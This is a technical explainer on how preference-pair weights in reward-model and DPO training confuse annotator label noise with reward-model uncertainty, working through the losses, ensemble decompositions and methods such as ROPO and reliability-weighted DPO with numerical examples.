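# Annotator noise and reward-model uncertainty in the weights given to preference pairs

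## Weights on preference pairs and two kinds of uncertainty

Developers train language models partly on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and an annotator's label recording which response is better. They use these pairs to train either a reward model, which scores each response, or the language model directly. Many training methods multiply each pair's contribution to the training loss by a weight that expresses confidence in that pair. Confidence can be low for two different reasons, annotator noise and reward-model uncertainty, which the formulas for the weights often do not distinguish.

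A reward model can predict a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer the first response for two different reasons. In one pair, the prompt asks for a polite email declining a meeting, and the two drafts differ only in a few unimportant words. The training data contain thousands of similar emails, and the model's prediction of 50% is correct because about half of annotators would pick each draft. In another pair, the prompt asks for a translation into Faroese, and one response contains a wrong verb that any reader of Faroese would catch. Nearly all of those readers would choose the other response, but the model still predicts 50% because its training data contain almost no Faroese.

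Any weight that depends only on the predicted probability is the same for these two pairs. Whether it should be the same depends on what the weight is for.

### The losses, and where the weight enters

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

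Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every response's score on a prompt doesn't change the predictions. A difference of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%.

Now call the response that the annotator preferred y_w and the other one y_l. The margin is m = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), and the reward-model loss on the pair is

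ℓ = −log σ(m).

Training lowers this loss by raising the margin. The gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 1 − σ(m), which is the probability the model assigns to the opposite label. At a prediction of 50%, the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, and the gradient's magnitude is one half. The email pair and the Faroese pair therefore have the same loss and the same gradient with respect to the margin.

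Direct preference optimization, or DPO, has the same loss with a different score inside it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on a reward: produce high-scoring responses while staying close to a fixed reference model π_ref, with a coefficient β that sets the price of drifting away. The language model that does this best has a known form,

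π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels from any difference between two responses to that prompt. What remains, β log(π / π_ref), is the implicit reward, and the DPO loss is −log σ(m) with the margin

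m = β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

No separate reward model is necessary, because the language model's own probabilities supply the scores.

The weighted loss over a dataset is, in either case,

L = Σ w_i ℓ_i.

If every w_i is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the total as including the pair twice, and a weight of 0 removes the pair. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant doesn't move the minimum, so only the ratios between weights matter.

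The DPO loss already weights each pair, because its gradient contains the factor σ(−m), which Rafailov and colleagues label "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". This factor comes from the logarithm in the loss, and reward-model training has it too. A per-pair weight multiplies it, so the gradient with respect to the margin has size w_i σ(−m_i). Some recent methods also put a weight elsewhere in the loss. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) puts a weight w between 0 and 1 inside the likelihood, so that the observed label has probability w p + (1 − w)(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that label. Setting w to one half makes the label uninformative and setting it to 0 reverses the label, whereas a weight of 0 in the weighted sum drops the pair.

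### Label noise and model uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put 50% on each answer to both questions, but a dictionary settles the second and nothing comparable settles the first. The email pair is like the coin, and the Faroese pair is like the Swahili word.

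Label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the randomness in the label that remains however well the reward model fits the same inputs. Its size depends on what those inputs include. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two overlapping classes separate cleanly once a second feature is added. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the responses has to treat any effect of the annotator's identity on the label as chance, including stable differences of taste. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that an even split among anonymous labels is compatible with coin-flip choices, two firmly opposed camps, or ties hidden by a forced choice.

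Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about the true score difference that more relevant data would reduce. Textbook definitions tend to omit the word "relevant", but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows why it is needed. In Young's construction, all the training data come from one region, where every label is a fair coin flip. The label in a second region is fixed, but data from the first region carry no information about it, so collecting more of them leaves the uncertainty about the second region unchanged. A single label from the second region would remove that uncertainty entirely. The email and Faroese pairs resemble this case. Another ten thousand emails would probably reduce the uncertainty about the Faroese pair very little, though a pretrained language model may transfer something from related languages, which Young's construction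 rules out.

Papers use these terms differently. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "model uncertainty" only for doubt about which family of models to fit, while Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, use it for epistemic uncertainty in general, the sense that matters for weights. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are not enough, since researchers have used "epistemic" for several distinct mathematical quantities.

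### Noise that Bradley–Terry predicts, and errors that it does not

At a true score difference of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 27% of labels will favour the worse response. Training does not need to correct for these labels, because their frequency is the evidence that the difference is 1 rather than 4.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about annotators behind the Bradley–Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution. The noise then depends only on the score difference, so a pair of long contracts and a pair of one-line jokes with the same difference must have equally noisy labels. *RewardUQ*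 (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, accordingly attributes all the label noise to the random draw of the label and treats the score as a deterministic function, subject only to model uncertainty. Some methods instead add Gaussian noise to the scores, which moves the predicted preference probabilities towards 50%.

Annotators also make errors that do not become rarer as the better response becomes more obvious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which used human comparisons of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, therefore assumes a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. The probability of a label for the better clip becomes 0.9 σ(d) + 0.05, where d is the true score difference. At a difference of 6, the probability of a contrary label is 0.25% under plain Bradley–Terry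 and 5.2% with the adjustment. Without the adjustment, one careless click on an obvious pair would have a large effect on the scores.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the error rate differ from pair to pair. In their model the annotator first forms a Bradley–Terry preference, with probability p for one of the responses, and then something reverses the recorded label with probability ε, so that the observed probability is

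(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p).

Christiano and colleagues' rule is the special case where ε is 0.05 everywhere. Xu and colleagues estimate ε from response length, perplexity (how improbable the text is under the language model) and reward margin, reasoning that long or convoluted responses tire annotators. When p = 0.5, the observed probability is 0.5 whatever ε is, so flipped labels on a near tie can't be detected and do no damage on average. When p = 0.98 and ε = 0.1, the observed probability falls to 0.88, and a reward model fitted without allowing for flips will underestimate the difference. Only flipped labels distort the Bradley–Terry fit, though people call near ties "noisy" too. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, accordingly has separate settings for Bradley–Terry randomness and random flips.

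A bias towards length differs again because it is systematic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model told to prefer the longer response reproduces 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those in PRISM, two public preference datasets. This lean is modest, and part of it may be legitimate, since a longer answer is sometimes better. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared responses of deliberately different quality, found that annotators chose the better one 66.9% of the time. Under an assumption about the role of length, it associates about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance with length, though the longer responses may also have been better.

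To the extent that the bias is real, it pushes labels the same way every time. Annotators then agree, and the reward model fits their labels closely. Label noise and model uncertainty are therefore both low on a pair with the wrong label, so a weight based only on those two quantities cannot detect the error.

### Splitting the total into two parts

A single reward model outputs only one probability per pair, and that probability is 50% for both the email pair and the Faroese pair. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires several plausible models, usually an ensemble of reward models for the same task. Let p_k be the probability from member k and p̄ the average over members. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives two ways to divide the total uncertainty, and *RewardUQ*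 applies both to preference labels.

The first uses variance. A label that is 1 with probability p̄ and otherwise 0 has variance p̄(1 − p̄), and

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p_k across members + mean of p_k(1 − p_k).

The second uses entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which natural logarithms give in units called nats:

H(p̄) = mutual information + mean of H(p_k).

In both equations the first term on the right measures model uncertainty and the second measures label noise.

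Suppose a two-member ensemble predicts {0.5, 0.5} on the email pair and {0.1, 0.9} on the Faroese pair. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, so each has a total variance of 0.25 and a total entropy of 0.693 nats. The members agree on the email pair, so all of its uncertainty is label noise. On the Faroese pair, each member is 0.4 from the average, so the variance across members is 0.4² = 0.16, and each member's own label variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

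| Pair | Predictions | Measure | Total | Model uncertainty | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | {0.5, 0.5} | Variance | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Emails | {0.5, 0.5} | Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Faroese | {0.1, 0.9} | Variance | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Faroese | {0.1, 0.9} | Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |

The mutual information is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters from seeing one label, as Depeweg and colleagues also derive. In the Faroese case, the two members are equally likely to be right, which amounts to 0.693 nats of uncertainty. One label moves the odds to 90 to 10 in favour of the member that predicted it, which leaves 0.325 nats, a reduction of 0.368. A label on the email pair does not change the odds. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) interprets the variance term similarly, as the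 expected reduction in squared error from learning the true probability. Model uncertainty is higher for the Faroese pair by both measures, but it makes up 64% of that pair's total uncertainty by variance and 53% by entropy.

The label-noise column records the noise that the ensemble members predict, which may differ from the noise among annotators. If 98% of Faroese readers would choose the correct translation, the true label variance is about 0.02, not 0.09. If readers divide evenly over a pair of Faroese lullabies, the true variance is 0.25, but the ensemble might well predict {0.1, 0.9} again, giving an estimate of 0.09. The estimate of label noise is therefore unreliable where model uncertainty is high.

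*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing methods for separating label noise from model uncertainty perform little better than chance once label noise is more than trivial. It also cites a proof that mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance. Preference labels are noisy enough to make the separation difficult. In comparisons of text summaries, Gleave and Irving judged that label noise varied greatly from pair to pair and was often large enough to obscure the model uncertainty.

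As properties of a pair, though, label noise and reward-model uncertainty can vary independently. The table below gives an example pair for each combination. Label noise here means noise among annotators competent to judge the pair, and the predictions are plausible ones for a two-member ensemble.

| | Label noise low | Label noise high |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uncertainty low** | Two answers to 17 × 6, one of them 102 and the other 112; the training data are full of arithmetic. Predictions for 102: {0.98, 0.98} | Two near-identical emails declining a meeting; the training data are full of emails. Predictions: {0.5, 0.5} |
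| **Model uncertainty high** | Two Faroese translations, one with an obviously wrong verb; the training data contain almost no Faroese. Predictions: {0.1, 0.9} | Two Faroese lullabies of equal merit; the training data contain almost no Faroese. Predictions: {0.1, 0.9} |

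## Weights computed from one model's margin or loss

Many methods for handling suspect labels compute the weight from a single model, usually the one being trained. They use the model's margin on the pair or its loss, which carry the same information. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1, the margin is −2.2 and the loss is 2.3. These methods give such a label less weight because it is probably wrong, an inference that is only as reliable as the model's prediction for the pair.

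### The probability that a label is clean

Let p be the model's probability that the annotator preferred the response the label favours. With a flip rate of ε, the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), as in Xu and colleagues' model, and the first term covers the case in which the label is clean, meaning unreversed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is clean is

(1 − ε)p / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

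The formula multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 4 when the flip rate ε is 0.2. At that rate, a label with p = 0.5 is clean with probability 0.8, and one with p = 0.1 is clean with probability 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31.

Suppose the label with p = 0.1 correctly marks the better of two Faroese translations. The 0.1 comes from one model, whose training data contained almost no Faroese. Another model that fits the same data equally well might give 0.7. If the two models are equally plausible, their predictions average 0.4, and the formula gives 0.32/0.44, or 0.73. Averaging the two models' separate answers, 0.31 and 0.90, would give 0.61, which is too low because the label is itself evidence for the model that gave it the higher probability. With the same flip rate, the label looks probably wrong only if one ignores model uncertainty and treats 0.1 as the known preference probability.

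Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the single-model version as a training weight w, which they describe as the posterior probability that the label is correct. They multiply the loss for the recorded label by w and the loss for the opposite label by 1 − w, then add the two. They estimate each annotator's reliability, 1 − ε, by averaging the weights on that annotator's labels. The gradient pushes the margin up by w − p, whereas ordinary DPO pushes it up by 1 − p. At p = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the push is 0.21 instead of 0.9.

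With a starting reliability of 0.9, the method raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.5% to 35.5% on data without deliberately flipped labels. Three other starting values gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%, so the size of the gain depends on the starting value.

### Reliability-weighted DPO

Luo and colleagues interpret their weight w, which sits inside the likelihood, as the probability that the annotation transmits the true preference. The push on the margin is

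(2w − 1)p(1 − p) / [wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)].

This equals 1 − p, the ordinary DPO push, when the label is trusted (w = 1), zero when it is uninformative (w = ½), and −p when it is reversed (w = 0).

If each pair's weight were unconstrained, w = 0 would give the best fit for every label with p below one half. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving w away from 1. The penalty grows with −log w and then levels off, so it stays finite even for a full reversal.

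The input to the weight is z, the pair's margin divided by a robust estimate of the spread of margins across pairs. On the first pass, w stays at exactly 1 unless z is below −c. Beyond that cut-off,

w = λ(1 + t) / [2t(1 + λ)], where λ = e^c − 1 and t = tanh(|z|/2).

For language models, Luo and colleagues set c to 0.85. The weight of a pair at z = −2 is then 0.66 after one pass and settles at about 0.64. Their other settings stop the weight from falling below 0.54, so these runs weakened labels but never reversed them.

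Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how reliably any method can detect reversed labels from one annotation per pair. Even when the true score difference d is known, if a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, the best possible test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 12% at a difference of 2. Identifying every reversed label among n pairs requires differences of about log n. For the 19,852 pairs in their experiment, this is 9.9, which corresponds to a preference probability of 99.995%.

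Their recovery guarantee is for large datasets. As the number of pairs grows, the method finds the direction of the true preferences and nearly all the flips, even if the share of flipped labels stays fixed. The proof assumes that

- the score difference is a linear function of a fixed number of features, and the pairs are independent draws spread across those features;
- few pairs are close to ties, and the score differences grow faster than log n;
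- every true weight is either 0 or 1;
- the initial fit points in the right direction, with an error that shrinks to zero.

These assumptions remove most of the model uncertainty before the weighting starts. If the number of features stays fixed while the number of pairs grows, every kind of pair eventually becomes common. With any finite dataset, the guarantee covers only pairs whose true difference is large relative to the error of the initial fit. It does not cover a Faroese pair that the initial fit gets badly wrong.

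The assumption about the initial fit can fail even when only a minority of labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues describe a case where labels are flipped exactly where the true preference and some other rule disagree. The recorded labels then follow the other rule, so DPO learns it, and reweighting from that starting point keeps the model near it. Luo and colleagues also state that their theorems don't cover their language-model settings.

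### ROPO, meta-reweighted DPO and CompassDPO

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, change the loss so that the push on the margin is

[4α / (1 + α)²] × (1 − p)(1 + αp),

with α = 14 in their main experiments. The push reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.46. It is 0.54 at p = 0.1 and approaches 0.25 as p approaches 0. They describe this as suppressing the gradients of samples with "high uncertainty", and they take a higher score for the rejected response as a sign of it. But a model can score the rejected response higher with great confidence. What the formula measures is contradiction, and it gives nearly its largest push to pairs at 50%, the ones that most people would call uncertain.

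Between rounds of training, ROPO also gives a weight of 0 to the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues note that this can discard important prompts, such as one written to reduce occupational discrimination. For each discarded prompt, they sample new responses, label the original responses as better than the new ones, and add back the candidate pair with the lowest loss. This restores the prompt but not the original comparison, and the replacement is the candidate pair whose label the model already fits best.

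In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) train a small network to set the weights. The network takes the margin m and the sum of the two implicit rewards, and outputs two numbers, a and b. The weight σ(am + b) multiplies the DPO loss, so the push becomes σ(am + b)(1 − p). They interpret this weight as the sample's reliability.

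The network needs its own training signal, and the main version uses no clean labels. It translates prompts into Chinese and back, then checks whether the language model still prefers the same responses. If the model gives one response a probability of at least 60% on the original prompt, that response is treated as the correct answer for the reworded prompt. A confident error is therefore treated as correct, and repeating it consistently lowers the network's loss.

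In *CompassDPO*, a renamed revision of wDPO, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the margin to find unreliable comparisons. After a warm-up, they mix the losses of a limited number of pairs to weaken updates that conflict with the preference direction emerging in training. They also softly cap the largest losses to try to keep useful gradients from hard examples. They report gains over DPO on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, especially when some preference labels are deliberately flipped.

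The next table shows how the other methods performed when researchers reversed a random share of the labels. The win rates are against different opponents, so only rows from the same experiment are comparable.

| Experiment | Opponent | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, reliability-weighted DPO | DPO without planted flips | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | – |
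| Same experiment, ordinary DPO | DPO without planted flips | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Liang and colleagues, ROPO on summaries (Mistral-7B) | Preferred summaries in the dataset | 79.0 | – | 77.8 | – | 75.8 |
| Same experiment, ordinary DPO | Preferred summaries in the dataset | 63.0 | – | 56.8 | – | 49.6 |
| Qu and colleagues, summaries | DPO at the same flip rate | – | – | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
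| Qu and colleagues, dialogue | DPO at the same flip rate | – | – | 65.1 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

In the last row, the method still leads, with 40.6% wins, about 17% losses and the rest ties. All three methods clearly help against random flips. Liang and colleagues attribute ROPO's 16-point lead when no flips were planted to errors already in the dataset, though the extra pairs that ROPO generates may also contribute.

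### How a correct label loses its influence

Suppose again that the model gives the correct label on a Faroese pair a probability of 0.1. Assume that each visit to the pair moves the margin by the size of the push, and that nothing else moves it. The model comes to prefer the correct translation after three visits under ordinary DPO, and after eight with the clean-label weight at ε = 0.2. With this weight, the label corrects the model less the further the model is from the truth. If the model starts at 0.01, ordinary DPO takes six visits and the weighted version takes more than 40. Training may well end before then, since Luo and colleagues made two passes through their data and Qu and colleagues made one.

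Training on other pairs can create the initial error. In DPO every margin starts at 0, because the language model starts as a copy of the reference model. If the English data favour longer responses, training on them may raise the score of a longer but wrong Faroese translation. The correctly labelled Faroese pair then has a negative margin and gets a low weight, so training does little to correct the margin, and the next weight is low too. ROPO's filter removes the label's influence entirely, and a reversed weight in reliability-weighted DPO would train the model to prefer the wrong translation even more.

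Estimating annotators' reliability can make this worse. Suppose an annotator labels only Faroese pairs, always correctly, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.1. If the annotator's estimated reliability starts at 0.8, the average weight is 0.31, and Cao and colleagues' full update makes this the new reliability estimate. If the model's predictions have not improved, the next weight is 0.05. This is below the model's probability of 0.1, so training now pushes the model away from the correct labels. Cao and colleagues' practical version updates the estimate gradually, which gives the model some time to learn.

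### Warm-up, weight floors and penalties

Defenders of these weights can reply that the methods have safeguards. The model trains on all the labels during a warm-up before the weights take effect, a minimum weight gives every label some influence, and a penalty discourages departures from full weight.

The warm-up in Luo and colleagues' language-model runs is short, at 43 of 621 updates. With 64 pairs per update, it covers 14% of the dataset. If a subject has ten pairs in random order, the warm-up includes one or two of them on average and has a 22% chance of including none. The learning rate is also rising throughout the warm-up. A full pass of ordinary DPO would train on every rare label once at full weight, but also on every flipped label. Liang and colleagues found that DPO's win rates with planted flips were generally lower after the second and third passes than after the first, so a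 long warm-up has a drawback.

The floor of 0.54 in the same runs provides little protection, because that method gives a label no influence at 0.5. By the gradient formula, a contradicted label at the floor keeps at most about 8% of its ordinary DPO push, and less than 2% at p = 0.1. ROPO's loss has a more useful floor, since the push at p = 0.1 is still more than half its maximum, but its filter then removes many of the labels that the floor would protect. In a test on Mistral-7B, the change of loss raised the win rate over DPO by 1.4 points at 20% flips and 3.7 points at 40%. Filtering added another 0.6 and 1.7 points, so about two-thirds of the combined gain came without discarding any pairs.

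Penalties and budgets limit how many labels lose weight. The penalty in reliability-weighted DPO is the same for every pair, and ROPO's 20% filter ranks pairs by loss alone. Neither depends on how much relevant data the model was trained on. A well-trained model will seldom strongly contradict a correct label on a common subject, so the correct labels that lose weight are probably disproportionately on rare subjects. Protecting those labels requires a separate estimate of model uncertainty, for example from several models.

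Qu and colleagues' alternative version trains the weighting network on clean labels. This is a more direct safeguard because a clean Faroese label could reveal the error, but the clean set would have to include Faroese. Qu and colleagues note that correct labels are not enough if the set does not represent the full range of preferences.

### What randomly planted flips can reveal

To address the concern about early errors, Cao and colleagues randomly flipped labels in copies of a dataset. Their estimates of annotator reliability closely tracked the true values, which they take as evidence that their method does not systematically down-weight correct labels. However, the estimated reliability is an average of the weights, so it can be accurate even if the weights on a small group of pairs are all wrong.

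Suppose a dataset has 20,000 pairs, 1% of them on rare subjects, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. A method gives the right weight, 0 or 1, to every label on the common subjects and the wrong weight to every label on the rare ones. It catches 3,960 of the 4,000 flips, a detection rate of 99%. It also wrongly rejects 160 correct labels, so 96% of its rejections are real flips. Its estimated reliability is 0.794, against a true value of 0.8. A reader could not tell from these figures that the method gives every correct label on the rare subjects a weight of 0.

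In Luo and colleagues' language-model runs, only 24% of the down-weighted labels were planted flips when the flip rate was 10%, and 50% were when it was 30%. The rest were labels from the original dataset. Some were presumably original errors or near ties, and others may have been correct labels on pairs that the model misjudged. Luo and colleagues counted every original label as clean, so their experiment cannot separate these cases. At 30% flips, the method's responses won more comparisons than ordinary DPO's, but it predicted held-out labels less accurately (61.2% against 65.3%). The lower accuracy is consistent with the loss of useful labels but does not establish it.

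Random flips also understate how much it matters which pairs are mislabeled. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on dialogue preferences after reversing 30% of the labels. One reward model's preferences changed on 23% of pairs when the highest-margin pairs were reversed and on 40% when the lowest-margin pairs were, close to the 44% from randomly flipping half of all labels. If the low-margin pairs had been true ties, reversing their labels should have made little difference, so many of them probably carried real information. The damage can also be hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% random flips.

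A more informative experiment would use subjects that are rare in the training data and have experts verify the labels. It would report the weights given to correctly labeled pairs, and the model's accuracy on those subjects, separately from the overall results. Deliberately flipping the same fraction of labels in rare and common subjects would also show whether the method can distinguish a wrong label from an unfamiliar pair.

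## Weights computed from disagreement among reward models

The spread of predictions across an ensemble of reward models can give some indication of how much relevant data lies behind them, which a single model's margin cannot show. Some methods turn this spread into a weight or penalty meant to reduce a pair's influence as disagreement grows.

A large spread among the reward models is not evidence that the label is wrong, though researchers have proposed penalizing pairs with a large spread as a remedy for mislabeled and ambiguous pairs. The spread also depends on how they build the ensemble and which scale they use to measure the spread.

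### What varies between the members

The reward models in an ensemble differ only in what their developer varies, which limits the kinds of uncertainty that their disagreement can reveal. *RewardUQ* lists the common ways to build these ensembles.

| Construction | What varies | What the members share |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | Starting values of new parameters, order of the training pairs | All the labels, the pretrained language model |
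| Bootstrapped or separate data | The labels that each member trains on | The pretrained model, the pool of annotators |
| Separate heads | A small network that turns a response's embedding into a score | The embedding, a list of numbers by which the language model represents the text |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | Small trainable additions to the layers, and therefore the embedding too | The pretrained weights underneath |
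| Dropout at prediction time | Which internal units a random mask switches off | A single training run |

Suppose a dataset contains only one Faroese pair, and its label is flipped. If the reward models in an ensemble differ only in their seeds, they all train on the flipped label and may all learn to prefer the wrong translation. Bootstrapping trains each model on a random sample of the dataset, drawn with replacement and equal to it in size, so any given pair is missing from about 37% of the samples. Models that did not train on the Faroese pair predict from other data, so the spread in the ensemble's predictions can show that the other models depend on a single label.

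Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five reward models on separate sets of about 10,000 comparisons each, with no prompt in common, so no label influenced more than one reward model. But each reward model had only a fifth of the data. In a simple statistical model, the spread among them would be about √5, or 2.2, times that of reward models trained on the whole set.

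Separate heads add little compute because the language model computes each embedding only once. But if the embedding contains no information about the wrong verb, the verb can't affect any head's score. Adapters can change the embedding, although they all still start from the same pretrained model. Gleave and Irving suspected that this shared starting point made the members of their own ensemble too similar.

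For a linear head, a formula can replace the ensemble. Let z be a response's embedding, and z⁺ and z⁻ the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair. The uncertainty of the score is approximately

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over the training pairs and λ sets the strength of the prior. The value of u is large when z points in a direction along which few training pairs differ. This is the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests; the full formula multiplies each term of the sum by p(1 − p). Reversing a label swaps z⁺ and z⁻, which leaves the simplified H unchanged. This estimate therefore does not respond to label noise at all. The spread of a bootstrapped ensemble does respond, because members that train on different samples also fit different errors.

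### Score offsets and shared errors

Training depends only on score differences, so each ensemble member's scores on a prompt contain an arbitrary constant. Suppose one member gives both email drafts a score of 1 and another gives both a score of 5. The standard deviation of each draft's score is 2, but both members predict a 50% chance that the first draft is preferred. The spread comes entirely from the arbitrary constant, which doesn't affect the predicted preference.

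The safest remedy is to compute each member's margin and then take the spread of the margins, which is 0 for these emails. *RewardUQ* instead adds a penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)² to the training loss, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the two scores, and describes this step as crucial and often overlooked. The penalty pushes the two scores towards being negatives of each other. If they are exact negatives, each member's scores are plus and minus half its margin, so the spreads of the two scores add up to the spread of the margin. Without the penalty, the sum can be far larger than the spread of the margin, as it is for the emails, where the sum is 4.

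Errors that all the ensemble members share are harder to remove. Training on different samples does not remove a bias found throughout the labels, such as the preference for longer responses, and the pretrained model can add other errors. Formenti and colleagues note that members may agree on an incorrect preference, and the spread on such a pair can be close to zero. Low disagreement therefore shows only that whatever was varied between members made little difference to the prediction.

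### Margin spread and probability spread

Researchers measure disagreement either in the margins or in the predicted probabilities. The slope of the logistic function at probability p is p(1 − p), so for small spreads

probability spread ≈ p(1 − p) × margin spread.

The spread in probability is approximately the spread in margin multiplied by p(1 − p). For a pair at a tie, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so a margin spread of 0.5 gives a probability spread of 0.125. For a pair with a margin of 3, p is 0.953 and p(1 − p) is 0.045, so a margin spread of 1.0 gives a probability spread of only 0.045. The second pair is therefore more uncertain than the first on the margin scale but less uncertain on the probability scale. The approximation is good enough here, since the exact probability spread is 0.122 for two ensemble members with margins of −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.051 for two with margins of 2 and 4.

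The probability scale suits label prediction because reward models with margins of 2 and 4 both predict that nearly all annotators will choose the same response. But the gap between 2 and 4 matters if reinforcement learning will later use the score as a reward, because the language model learns to raise the score itself.

Margin spread can also make the clearest pairs appear the most uncertain. Suppose the ensemble members' margins differ only by an overall scale factor that varies by 10% between them, perhaps because some trained for longer. The members agree about every preference, but the spread on each pair is 10% of the margin's size, so it is greatest for the pairs with the largest margins.

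### Preference strength from ten reward models

In an early large-scale use of this kind of ensemble, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies. They trained all ten on the same pairs, in different random orders. For each pair, they computed the standard deviation of the ten margins and the mean, which they call preference strength.

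The standard deviation was lowest in the middle of the range of mean margins and rose towards both ends. The paper's three example pairs follow the same pattern. The last column below converts their figures using the approximation above.

| Prompt | Wang and colleagues' category | Mean margin | Margin spread | Probability spread (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a running routine | Ambiguous | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 0.055 |
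| Studying for a test | Incorrect label | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.002 |
| A singer's home address | Strong preference | 9.16 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

A weight that falls as the spread in margins grows, such as the inverse of the variance, would favour the ambiguous pair. Inverse-variance weighting would give it about 20 times the weight of the pair in which one response refuses to disclose a home address and the other discloses one. When spread is measured in probabilities instead of margins, the order is reversed, and the ambiguous pair has by far the largest spread.

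Wang and colleagues suggest that strong preferences and serious errors make consensus difficult, and that clear pairs may contain simple patterns that the models learn in fragile ways. Differences in overall scale could also produce much of the U-shaped relation between margin and spread. If each of the ten models multiplied all its margins by its own factor, and those factors varied by about 10%, that alone would give spreads of 0.59 at a mean margin of −5.86 and 0.92 at 9.16, close to the actual 0.75 and 0.99.

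The mean margin predicted wrong labels much better than the spread did. Wang and colleagues sorted a validation set by mean margin, divided it into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 relabel the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the highest group, 54.4% in the group near zero and 16.4% in the lowest. GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases, such as favoring longer responses, but shared bias alone can't easily explain a range this wide.

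They then sorted the training data by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths had below-chance accuracy on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and the remaining six did considerably better, although the highest tenth did not produce the best model. Reversing the labels of the two lowest tenths improved the models trained on them. This adds little evidence, since reversing every label tends to turn a model that is usually wrong into one that is usually right.

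If a reward model trained on one tenth of the data scores below chance, the labels in that tenth contradict the validation labels. They may be errors or the choices of a minority of annotators with consistent but different tastes. Accuracy near 50% may mean that the pairs are near ties, which teach a model little, but a tenth made up of correctly labeled Faroese pairs would also leave accuracy near 50% on an English validation set.

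The sorting has a more basic flaw, because the ten models scored labels that they had trained on. Training raises the margin of every recorded label in all ten models. A wrong label that the models memorized can end up among the strong preferences, and a rare pair that all ten fitted can show little disagreement. About a quarter of the training pairs still had negative mean margins, which is a reason to suspect their labels. The comparison with GPT-4 avoids the problem because it used validation pairs. For training pairs, one could score each pair only with models that had not trained on it.

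### Uncertainty-penalized DPO

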